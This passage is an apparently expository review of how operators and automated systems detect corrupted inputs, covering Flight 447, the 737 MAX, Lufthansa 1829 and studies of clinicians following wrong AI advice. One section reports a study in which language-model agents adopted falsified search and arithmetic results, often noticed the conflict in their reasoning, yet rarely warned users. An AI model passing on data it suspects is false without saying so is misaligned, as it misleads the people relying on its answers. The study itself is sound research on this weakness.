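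Both pilots noticed the problem with the inputs, remarking on the loss of speed readings about ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected. But they did not carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which includes switching off the flight director. The message screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not its cause. The second pilot tried to help by switching the source of the speed on his colleague's display. The original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

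The same crew also disregarded a correct warning. The stall warning sounded briefly at 2:10:10 and then persistently from 2:10:51, but neither pilot mentioned it. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the second stall warning, and the investigators could not rule out that the pilots failed to recognise the new sound. The pilots may also have disbelieved the warning. Crews in similar incidents had usually considered it surprising and irrelevant.

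The BEA compared the accident with 13 other flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Yet four of the crews did not recognise that the airspeed was unreliable, and the investigators found no sign that any crew applied the official procedure. Most concentrated on flying the aircraft, either keeping its normal cruising attitude or descending. A simulation of Flight 447 suggested that without the pilot's control inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude.

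The four crews stayed safe without identifying the bad input, while the crew of Flight 447 noticed the loss of speed readings and still crashed. The BEA could study only the 13 flights with enough data, so they are not a representative sample, and the failures were fairly short. But they show that an operator's safety can depend less on detecting bad data than on having a sensible way to act without reliable data.

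### Wrong advice in recent studies

Most recent experiments test whether people resist wrong advice when the information about the case is accurate. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five of them, with 1,074 participants in total. In several, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. This design helps distinguish mistakes caused by the AI's advice from mistakes people made because the case was hard.

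In one of these studies, 244 people made 24 judgements about art, and the AI was wrong in five. On those five, accuracy fell from 51.2% for first answers to 34.0% for final answers. In a similar study of 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. The professionals' accuracy fell less, but they also benefited less from good advice, correcting about 10% of their initial mistakes when the AI was right, compared with about 31% among the art participants. In the art study, participants who did better when the advice was wrong also tended to do worse when it was right, so some of their apparent skill at spotting errors may have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

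Wrong advice did not always do measurable harm. In a trip-planning study, when the AI was wrong, participants' average accuracy was 47.3% before its advice and 45.7% after. A reader who saw only the final figure might blame the AI for mistakes participants would have made anyway.

The chess study tested whether people notice when a good aid becomes a poor one. For one group, the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the first 20 of 30 trials. Participants had chosen an advantageous move in 69.6% of the ten trials before the change. This fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and recovered to only 32.8% in the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no similar drop. Participants had only ten trials to adapt, so a longer study might have found a fuller recovery. Liu also inspected the datasets while developing the measures for the reanalysis,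 so the results are better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to confirming them.

Experienced clinicians can be badly misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, using suggestions that the researchers had invented and presented as an AI's. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An aid that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases may be unlike one that a hospital would use.

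*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised trial with a more informative control group. Physicians interviewed simulated patients while an AI suggested diagnoses, which were visible to them in one condition and hidden in the other. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) with visible suggestions and 19 of 47 (40.4%) with hidden ones. The difference was not statistically significant. The matches in the hidden condition suggest that some cases mislead both the physician and the AI, so counting every match as blind obedience would exaggerate automation bias.

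Checking the AI's sources does not reliably protect operators from wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians were more willing to follow the model when it cited a source that appeared to support its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. With such a source, they corrected 77% of their own mistakes after good advice, compared with 34% without one. But they kept their own correct answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without one.

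Errors may also do little damage if they are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists were less accurate with the AI than without it in 32 readings, and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. These figures reflect an AI error rate of about 2% and would not apply if a scanner fault corrupted the system's images.

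### What makes detection more likely

Of the cases described here in detail, only the hotline and Flight 447 involved corrupted inputs. The others tested wrong outputs.

| Case | Were the inputs corrupted? | What else could the person check? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Yes, database queries returned false zeros | The call and the original records |
| Flight 447 (BEA) | Yes, ice probably blocked the speed probes | Pitch and engine thrust |
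| Monitoring aid (Skitka) | No, researchers planted wrong instructions and omissions | Gauges and a map that were always right |
| Art, dermatology and chess (Liu) | No, the AI gave wrong advice on some trials | The case or chessboard, and their own first answer |
| Mammography (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | No, researchers planted wrong suggestions | The mammogram |
| Simulated consultations (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*) | No, the AI made its own mistakes | The simulated patient |

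To tell when inputs are wrong, an operator needs information that is unaffected by the fault. At the hotline, the fault occurred between the records and the model, so workers who opened the records saw the correct values. If a clerk had entered a false record, both the worker and the model would have used it. On Flight 447, the false speeds affected the displays, the flight director and the automatic controls, and probably silenced the stall warning for a few seconds. Pitch and thrust readings were still reliable, and the official procedure is to fly by those.

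People can use sound evidence only if they have time to look at it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having time to inspect the records contributed to the hotline workers' success. The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, and the pilots had less than a minute before the persistent stall warning. But time alone is not enough, since the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still adopted wrong grades. People also don't always override recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

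Practising without the aid probably also helps. The hotline workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether staff who start with the tool would do as well. The two pilots in the cockpit when Flight 447's speed readings failed had practised stalls in a simulator only at low altitude, where they expected the warning. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced participants' accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

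These comparisons cannot separate the effect of practice without an aid from that of general experience, which can also have drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, found that examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct initial diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was also correct.

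Large errors are usually easier to notice, though this depends on what the operator compares them with. If a displayed removal score is more than 12 points too low, it conflicts with a file full of earlier cases, but an error of one point creates no such conflict. On some of the 13 comparable flights, the recorded speed fell below 100 knots, which is far too slow for a cruising airliner. But on two of them, two wrong speed readings agreed with each other, and the crew switched the autopilot back on.

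## Can the equipment detect its own bad inputs?

Wrong readings that agree with each other can mislead equipment that tests its own inputs. Every automatic test compares a reading with a reference, such as a fixed limit, another sensor or past data, and works only if the fault has not affected that reference.

### Range and plausibility checks

The simplest check rejects any value outside fixed limits. If the hospital's program had a ceiling of 2,000 for creatinine, it would reject a typed 8,800 and accept 188. Designers can also limit how fast a value may change. Many laboratories do this with a delta check, which compares a patient's new result with the previous one.

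An overnight jump in creatinine from 84 to 188 would probably fail a delta check. But the same jump triggers the kidney alert, because a sudden rise is also a sign of kidney failure. The check therefore can't distinguish a typing error from the disease, and can at most prompt someone to repeat the test. Comparing related quantities is more informative. Failing kidneys usually raise blood urea too, so a doubled creatinine with an unchanged urea is suspicious.

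A sensor that freezes at an ordinary value passes any range check. A program can look for readings that never change, but a working sensor's readings may also barely change in smooth cruising flight. Rejecting extreme values can also be dangerous, as when it silenced the stall warning on Flight 447.

### Two sensors and the Boeing 737 MAX

A second sensor can reveal a fault even when each reading looks plausible, but it can't show which of the two is wrong. Designers can have the equipment shut down whatever depends on the readings when the two disagree, or they can leave the choice to a person.

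The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the angle was high. The original MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any given flight. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a malfunction and counteract it.

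Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor had read about 21 degrees too high since its installation because of an earlier miscalibration. MCAS used that sensor and pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft's software could display a message that the two sensors disagreed, but only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which this one lacked. The committee also concluded that the assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong, even though they had followed industry guidelines.

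Boeing's assumption failed with this crew but had held the day before, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. That crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tailplane and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. A simple plausibility check could have rejected the left reading, whereas the Lion Air error would have been much harder to catch without comparing the two sensors. The Ethiopian crew switched off the tailplane motor but then could not move the tailplane by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying too fast.

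The US Federal Aviation Administration described the redesign in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Every 737 MAX now displays a message when the sensors disagree, and pilots must train for these faults in a simulator.

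The software compares the 737's two sensors and shuts MCAS down if they disagree, but it can't identify the faulty one. It also can't detect an error that both sensors share. Shutting MCAS down is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The same approach worked less well on Flight 447, where the automatic shutdown left the crew with the hardest part of the job, much as Bainbridge had warned.

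### Three sensors and Lufthansa 1829

With three sensors, a computer can discard the reading that disagrees with the other two and carry on. If each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, at least two fail on about three flights in a million. But if ice also blocks two sensors at once on one flight in 100,000, the total rises to about 13 in a million, so shared causes can easily cause more of these failures than coincidence does.

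Comparing measurements from several systems can still catch errors that a crew misses. ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes an airliner on which blocked drain holes in the speed probes produced wrong readings in all three measuring systems at various times during take-off and climb. The crew didn't notice the false speeds, but the equipment detected them, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust control, and displayed an alert that required the crew to compare the three speeds. The equipment's comparison probably worked because the three systems were not all wrong in the same way at the same time.

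On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao in the rain. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same wrong values, 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, the German air accident investigation agency.

The A321's computers protect it from stalling by lowering the nose when the angle of attack passes a threshold. This threshold falls as the aircraft's speed rises relative to the speed of sound. The frozen readings were below the threshold at first, but it fell to their level as the aircraft accelerated. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the computers calculated an angle 0.3 degrees above the threshold and pushed the nose down.

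The co-pilot pulled his stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the descent still reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. For most of the next hour he had to keep pulling to hold that height.

The third sensor was working throughout. The computers monitored all three readings and rejected any that strayed too far from their average, but as long as the first two sensors passed this test, the computers used only those two to control the aircraft. The test favoured the two frozen sensors because they agreed with each other. If two sensors show a and the third shows b, the average is (2a + b)/3. The third reading differs from this average by two thirds of the gap between a and b, while the other two differ by one third. The third reading therefore always reaches the rejection limit first, even if it is correct.

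The computers rejected the working sensor about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Rejecting it did not start the descent, because the computers were already designed not to use its reading to control the aircraft. Using the middle of the three values would not have solved the problem either if the true angle was below both frozen readings.

The crew knew something was wrong, but their handbook had no procedure for it. A maintenance display showed a fault message for the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested turning off its air-data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, and nothing changed. The aircraft had also transmitted the angle readings automatically, and when the technicians reviewed them, they suspected that the first two sensors had frozen. About 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew turned off the second unit. This disabled the stall protection,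 and the aircraft flew normally again. The automatic comparison had flagged the third sensor when the first two were at fault, and people with the separate readings and enough time found the error.

Before the Lufthansa incident, the European aviation regulator, EASA, had already published an emergency procedure for blocked sensors on some aircraft in the A320 family, which includes the A321 (EASA, 2012). Pilots were to bypass the vote by turning off two of the three air-data units if the nose dropped and pulling back did not stop it. After the incident, Airbus recommended the same step and EASA made a corresponding procedure mandatory (BFU report). Later changes dealt with the equipment itself. Airbus told airlines to speed up the removal of a certain type of sensor, and EASA allowed them to drop the procedure for some combinations of sensors and flight computers.

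Frozen sensors can also keep stall protection from activating when the crew needs it. In 2008 an A320 crashed near Perpignan during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and it froze at high altitude. The pilots later slowed down to test the stall protection, expecting it to activate, but the frozen sensors did not register the rising angle.

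### Inputs unlike the training data

A system that learns from examples can compare a whole case with the cases it learned from. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One simple method measures how far the new case lies from the average, taking into account which values normally rise together. For two measurements, the squared distance is

D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which each value exceeds its average, and ρ is the correlation between them.

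In an invented set of patients, creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.8. If both values are two standard deviations above average, D² is about 4.4. If creatinine is equally high but urea is average, D² is about 11.1. If the values follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one patient in nine has a D² of at least 4.4, but only about one in 260 has a D² of at least 11.1. The method can therefore flag a mistyped creatinine even when neither value is remarkable by itself.

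Images contain too many values for this calculation to work well on the raw data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) instead uses the probability that an image classifier assigns to its top answer. This probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, although classifiers can also give a wrong answer a high probability.

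Equipment that has learned what normal data look like can still fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models then gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to photographs like those in their training data.

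Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would flag some correct inputs and miss some bad ones. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses may have unusual values that are all correct. A frozen sensor may show the most common value in the training data, so the detector would not flag it. If many training records contain the same copying error, the system will learn to treat that error as normal.

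### When to withhold a recommendation

A doubtful input leaves the question of what the system should do about it. It can abstain and pass the case to a person, which researchers also call deferral or triage. Let x be the information the system has about a case, a(x) the chance that its recommendation is right, and m(x) the chance that the person decides correctly alone. If all errors are equally serious, the simplest rule is

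recommend if a(x) ≥ m(x); otherwise abstain.

For the invented kidney program, which is right in 95% of cases with good inputs and 50% of cases with bad ones, a(x) depends on q, the probability that this patient's inputs are bad:

a(x) = 0.95(1 − q) + 0.50q = 0.95 − 0.45q

Suppose the mismatch between creatinine and urea puts q at 60%. The program's recommendation then has a 68% chance of being right. If the doctor would be right 80% of the time on her own, the program should abstain. But if she would rely on the same mistyped number and be right only 60% of the time, the program should still give its recommendation. In either case, repeating the blood test would be better if there is time.

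The rule depends on an accurate estimate of q. On Flight 1829, two sensors agreed closely, so a calculation based on their agreement would have put q near zero and produced a confident recommendation. Designers also usually estimate a(x) from past cases, most of which had good inputs, so the estimate may be much too high for a false value that looks familiar.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, write the rule in a more general form that allows for unequal costs. They choose the recommendations R that maximise the average value of

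Y(R) if the system recommends R, and Y(D) if it abstains,

where Y is the value of the outcome and D is the decision that the person would make without the system. They point out that this treats people as following every recommendation, and as deciding the remaining cases exactly as they would if the system did not exist. Neither may be true.

In one experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 decisions about whether to hire invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. Either fact, used perfectly, would have led to the correct decision 76% of the time. Participants without recommendations were correct 69.5% of the time. Accuracy was 76.2% with an algorithm that always recommended the decision most likely to be right for the applicant's personality type, and 78.8% when the algorithm made no recommendation for two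 of the five types.

The highest score, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that never abstained. McLaughlin and Spiess had designed its recommendations for the two jobs where participants could not be sure of the answer, and left out the third, for which every applicant was good. A version that combined this design with abstention had a statistically indistinguishable score of 80.1%. Abstention helped, but so did tailoring the advice to what people didn't already know. The experiment shows how deferral can combine two sources of knowledge, but it didn't test whether deferral protects people from false data, because all the information was accurate.

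### How people respond when advice is missing

Abstention can also affect how people treat the recommendations they still receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in a preregistered experiment, one whose plans were recorded before the data were collected. The analysis covered 455 people who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

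The AI gave one group advice on every decision but showed the other "No advice available" on two of the four middle decisions. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both received advice.

Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, it lowered acceptance from 73.4% to 68.1%. That drop was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Participants' self-rated skill, rather than their actual accuracy, explained how they responded.

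Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the self-described experts' acceptance of advice more than it increased their acceptance. When their first answers were wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted it 60.6% of the time early on and 67.2% later. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the statistical model this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. The expert group had only 115 participants, so the details are uncertain.

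In place of the two abstentions, the comparison group saw the AI recommend alternatives that were sometimes no better than the participants' own choices. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that these disagreements had put the experts off, but part of the benefit of abstaining might still come from removing advice that was not worth reading.

The experiment provides little evidence about bad inputs, because the researchers withheld advice at random and all the advice participants received was sound. They had told participants that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but its silence carried no information about the case. A kidney program that abstains because two measurements conflict gives the doctor a reason to check the patient's data. The experiment could not show whether she would do so or just decide from the same record. Greater acceptance of the program's advice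 would also be harmful if its later recommendations were wrong.

### Could an AI system check the inputs?

An AI checker could read every record without tiring as people do when they watch a screen. It could look for conflicts that no programmer had written a rule for, such as an allergy entry that contradicts a note about a past treatment. But it would have to recognise false data and act on what it found.

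*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) reports how 14 language models handled corrupted information. The models worked as agents, meaning they could decide when to use a tool such as a web search. They answered 418 factual questions after another program had rewritten their search results to contain a false answer.

When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the agents adopted it in 68.0% of the runs in which it appeared. When it was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, they adopted it in 12.6%. Invented names and implausible numbers or dates fell in between, at 36.9%. Like range checks, the agents were least likely to reject errors that looked like real answers.

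Even on questions that an agent's model usually answered correctly without searching, the agent adopted the plausible false answer in 56.4% of runs. Many of the 14 models were small, but Yang and colleagues also tested four larger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on some of the questions. The larger models adopted the false answer about half the time overall, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching.

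The agents often reported false information even after noticing a conflict. In a separate test, researchers changed the results of a program the agents used for arithmetic. Two of the models provided their full written reasoning. When they reported a wrong result, this reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and contained the correct number at least 64% of the time. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false information included a warning to the user.

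The researchers could also distinguish corrupted arithmetic results from correct ones almost perfectly by examining the internal activity of three models. This suggests that a developer might build a detector that reads that activity. Using it to steer the models' answers worked less well. Strong steering made the models adopt fewer false results, but it also made them less accurate when the results were correct.

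Instructions produced a similar trade-off. When Yang and colleagues told six of the models to compare search results with their own knowledge, adoption of plausible false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%. But accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%, so the models overrode correct results more often, as people do when they become too suspicious. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool use reduced adoption to 70.0% without changing accuracy. For arithmetic, the same instruction reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%.

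These agents' job was to answer questions, not to check inputs, and a dedicated checker might do better. The setting matters, since the six models adopted false arithmetic results 40.2% of the time when the results came from their own tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same results appeared as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the models had access to the tool, so the stated source alone may not explain the gap.

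Like a human operator, an AI checker needs a source that the fault has not reached. If it reads only the hospital's electronic record, it gets the same incorrect value of 188 as the doctor and the kidney program. It might detect that the patient's urea has not changed and prompt another test, which would be useful. If the hospital gives it access to the analyser's own memory, it can find the correct value of 88, but so could a few lines of ordinary code that compare the two numbers.

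## Does showing operators the quality of the inputs help?

Equipment that can't determine whether its data are reliable can still show the operator that they are in doubt. Displays differ in how much they show. The kidney program could display only its proposal to halve the dose, or also include the jump in creatinine that prompted it. It could add how often its alerts are right, its confidence level for this one, or whether the patient's urea has risen too.

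Researchers have tested each of these kinds of information, mostly in simulators or online. However, their displays usually described the system or its answer rather than marking a particular input as doubtful, so the results apply to bad inputs only by inference.

### A description or a command

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or its tailplane stall, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but usually recovers from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. A pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse.

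Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two displays for pilots flying in icing conditions. A status display describes the aircraft's condition, such as ice on the tailplane, and a command display shows what the pilot should do about it. Nine pilots flew with the status display, nine with the command display and nine with no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, and the aid was wrong on some of them.

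In Sarter and Schroeder's study, pilots handled icing better with a status display or a command display than with neither, provided the display was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots without one, especially if it gave commands or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore favour status displays over command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable, which is rare.

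A likely reason is that a description leaves the pilot to choose a response. A pilot who reads that ice has built up on the tailplane may notice, while deciding what to do, that the aircraft isn't behaving as expected. A command removes the need to decide. The flight director bars that probably influenced the pilot of Flight 447 were also commands. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because each group had only nine pilots.

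For the doctor, "halve the dose" is a command and "creatinine has risen from 84 to 188" is a description. The description shows her the mistyped number, so she can question it, but that doesn't help if she believes it.

### How often the system is right

A display can also state the system's overall reliability. This matters for combat-identification aids, which help soldiers tell friends from enemies by sending out a signal that a friendly soldier's transponder answers automatically. If no answer arrives, the aid displays "unknown". The missing input makes this response unreliable, because the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

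Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told half of their participants how reliable their target-identification aid was. When the aid's reliability changed, these participants were better than the others at adjusting how readily they treated a target as hostile. Neyedli and colleagues (2011) built the reliability information into the aid's display, so users did not have to remember it.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine, and in some blocks of trials an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The aid had two settings and was right in 83% of images at both. Per 100 images, the low setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the high setting produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The researchers told half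 of the participants which setting the aid was on and what its false-alarm rate was.

Participants who did not know the aid's setting reported mines more readily when the aid was set to do so, although mines were no more common. Those who knew the setting hardly changed how readily they reported mines, and they trusted the aid more, but they were not measurably better at detecting mines. Across both groups, accuracy was 81% with the aid on its low setting and 82% on its high one, compared with 84% in the second of two blocks without the aid. If the participants' errors had been independent of the aid's, ideal users could have reached about 92% accuracy with it.

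The false-alarm rate was probably the wrong figure to give. A user who sees a rectangle needs to know how often rectangles are right, which was 39 times in 45 at the low setting and 45 in 57 at the high one. When no rectangle appears, the high setting is more reliable, because 38 of 43 such images had no mine, compared with 44 of 55 at the low setting. The instructions were also misleading. They gave the false-alarm rate at the high setting as 24% of trials, but it was 24% of the images without mines, or 12% of all trials. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research should test telling operators what share of warnings are real. That share would be much lower at sea if most images contained no mine.

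Even a well-chosen figure describes the average case. A doctor who knows that 95% of the program's recommendations are right when its inputs are good can't tell from that number whether today's input is mistyped.

### How sure the system is this time

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tried to solve this problem for in-flight icing. Their aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated graph of its confidence.

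The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, which matters because the two kinds of stall need opposite actions.

Spain and Bliss found in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* that people can follow an aid's likelihood estimates closely. Forty-one students saw simulated radar images for one second each, and after each image the aid estimated how likely it was to contain a target. In sets of 24 high-quality images, students reported an average of 18.4 targets when the estimate was 75%, 12.5 when it was 50% and 8.2 when it was 25%. The estimates were accurate, so the sets contained 18, 12 and 6 targets.

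When the estimate was 75%, students reported a target in 63% of the high-quality images that had none, compared with 26% when the estimate was 25%. This doesn't show that the ratings did harm, though Spain and Bliss regard it as a drawback of them. Someone who believes an accurate estimate should report targets more readily as it rises, and will then misjudge a larger share of the few empty images. At 75%, a set has 18 targets and only 6 empty images, so 63% of the empty ones is about four false alarms. At 25%, it has 18 empty images, and 26% of those is nearly five.

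The aid's reputation also affected how many targets students reported when the images were poor. At an estimate of 50%, they reported 15.7 targets per set if the researchers had described the aid as highly advanced, but 12.8 if they had called it obsolete. With high-quality images, the description made no significant difference. People who can't see the inputs clearly may therefore rely on a system's reputation, even though it doesn't show whether the current data are sound.

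*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no overall benefit from confidence ratings. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, how much each of these mattered for the mission, and conditions such as rain along the route. A program recommended a vehicle and was right in 75% of missions. The students had 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice, and then learned whether they and the program had been right.

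For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told them that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. Students accepted 91% of right recommendations with the higher label and 87% with the lower one. They rejected 64% of wrong recommendations with the higher label and 74% with the lower one. The higher label made students more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, but the labels did not help them tell the difference. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the effects roughly cancelled out, and these students did no better overall than those without labels.

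The difference from the icing study may arise because low-confidence advice in that study was usually wrong. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right on 89% of trials when its confidence was high but on only 25% when it was low. If there are two options, a pilot who always does the opposite of low-confidence advice will be right 75% of the time instead of 25%. Pilots commonly reported rejecting all such advice, which helped on average but meant they also rejected it when it was right. Doing the opposite of advice that is right 60% of the time would succeed only 40% of the time. The lower label could show the students where to check more carefully, but by itself it gave them no reason to choose the other vehicle.

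The students could also do the task well alone, choosing correctly in about 83% of practice missions, and they had no second task. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms, which can show "potentially too high" as well as "too high", have helped people who did have one. A pilot who also has to fly the aircraft may benefit more from a quick indication of when checking is worth the effort. The earlier experiments with coloured dots, in which confidence ratings made little difference, also had no second task.

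Confidence ratings can also mislead when inputs are bad, because a program usually calculates its confidence from the same data as its answer. The kidney program could report high confidence in a warning based on the mistyped 188. Tatasciore and colleagues warn of this problem for systems that have missed information or can't access it. Their students rejected fewer wrong recommendations when the stated confidence was high, so a high rating based on a false input could make the doctor less likely to catch the error than no rating would.

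### What the system took into account

The same students did benefit from seeing more of the program's working. In one block of 100 missions, the screen showed only how the program had weighted travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. In another, it also showed the scores the program had calculated for each vehicle and the conditions it had included. In both blocks, a map showed the actual conditions. If the program had left out rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the program's score, so a student could find the omission by comparing the two.

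Some wrong recommendations came from an overlooked condition, which is much like a missing input. Others came from a miscalculated effect, which is an error in the model, and some combined both. A tenth of the correct recommendations also contained an error, but it did not change which vehicle was better. Students who rejected every recommendation with a visible flaw would therefore have rejected some correct ones.

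Students without confidence labels accepted 85% of correct recommendations with the basic display and 91% with the fuller one. With the fuller display, they also decided about a second faster, and their d′, which here measures how well they told correct recommendations from wrong ones, rose from 1.79 to 2.18. But they rejected only slightly more of the wrong recommendations (73%, up from 72%). The fuller display therefore reduced mistaken overrides but barely increased correct ones. Students with labels showed the same pattern.

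These rates imply that accuracy rose from about 82% to about 87%, which is still a useful gain. A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. However, students failed to reject 27% of the wrong recommendations even when the screen showed them what the program had done, which is discouraging for the detection of bad inputs.

Other research also suggests that this kind of transparency helps on average. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy but made people depend more on automation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, from the same Australian research group as the vehicle experiment, estimates a smaller improvement of 0.43 standard deviations, based on the group's earlier studies.

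More information can also make oversight worse. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more information about a system's reasoning rejected less of its wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. They suggest that people may not always study the information closely enough to check the advice.

Expecting errors may make people look more closely. Before each block of trials, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable a program was. A fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but did not prevent them from accepting it when they knew reliability was high. If the same happens at work, people who use a very reliable program may be the least likely to examine a display that would expose a rare bad input.

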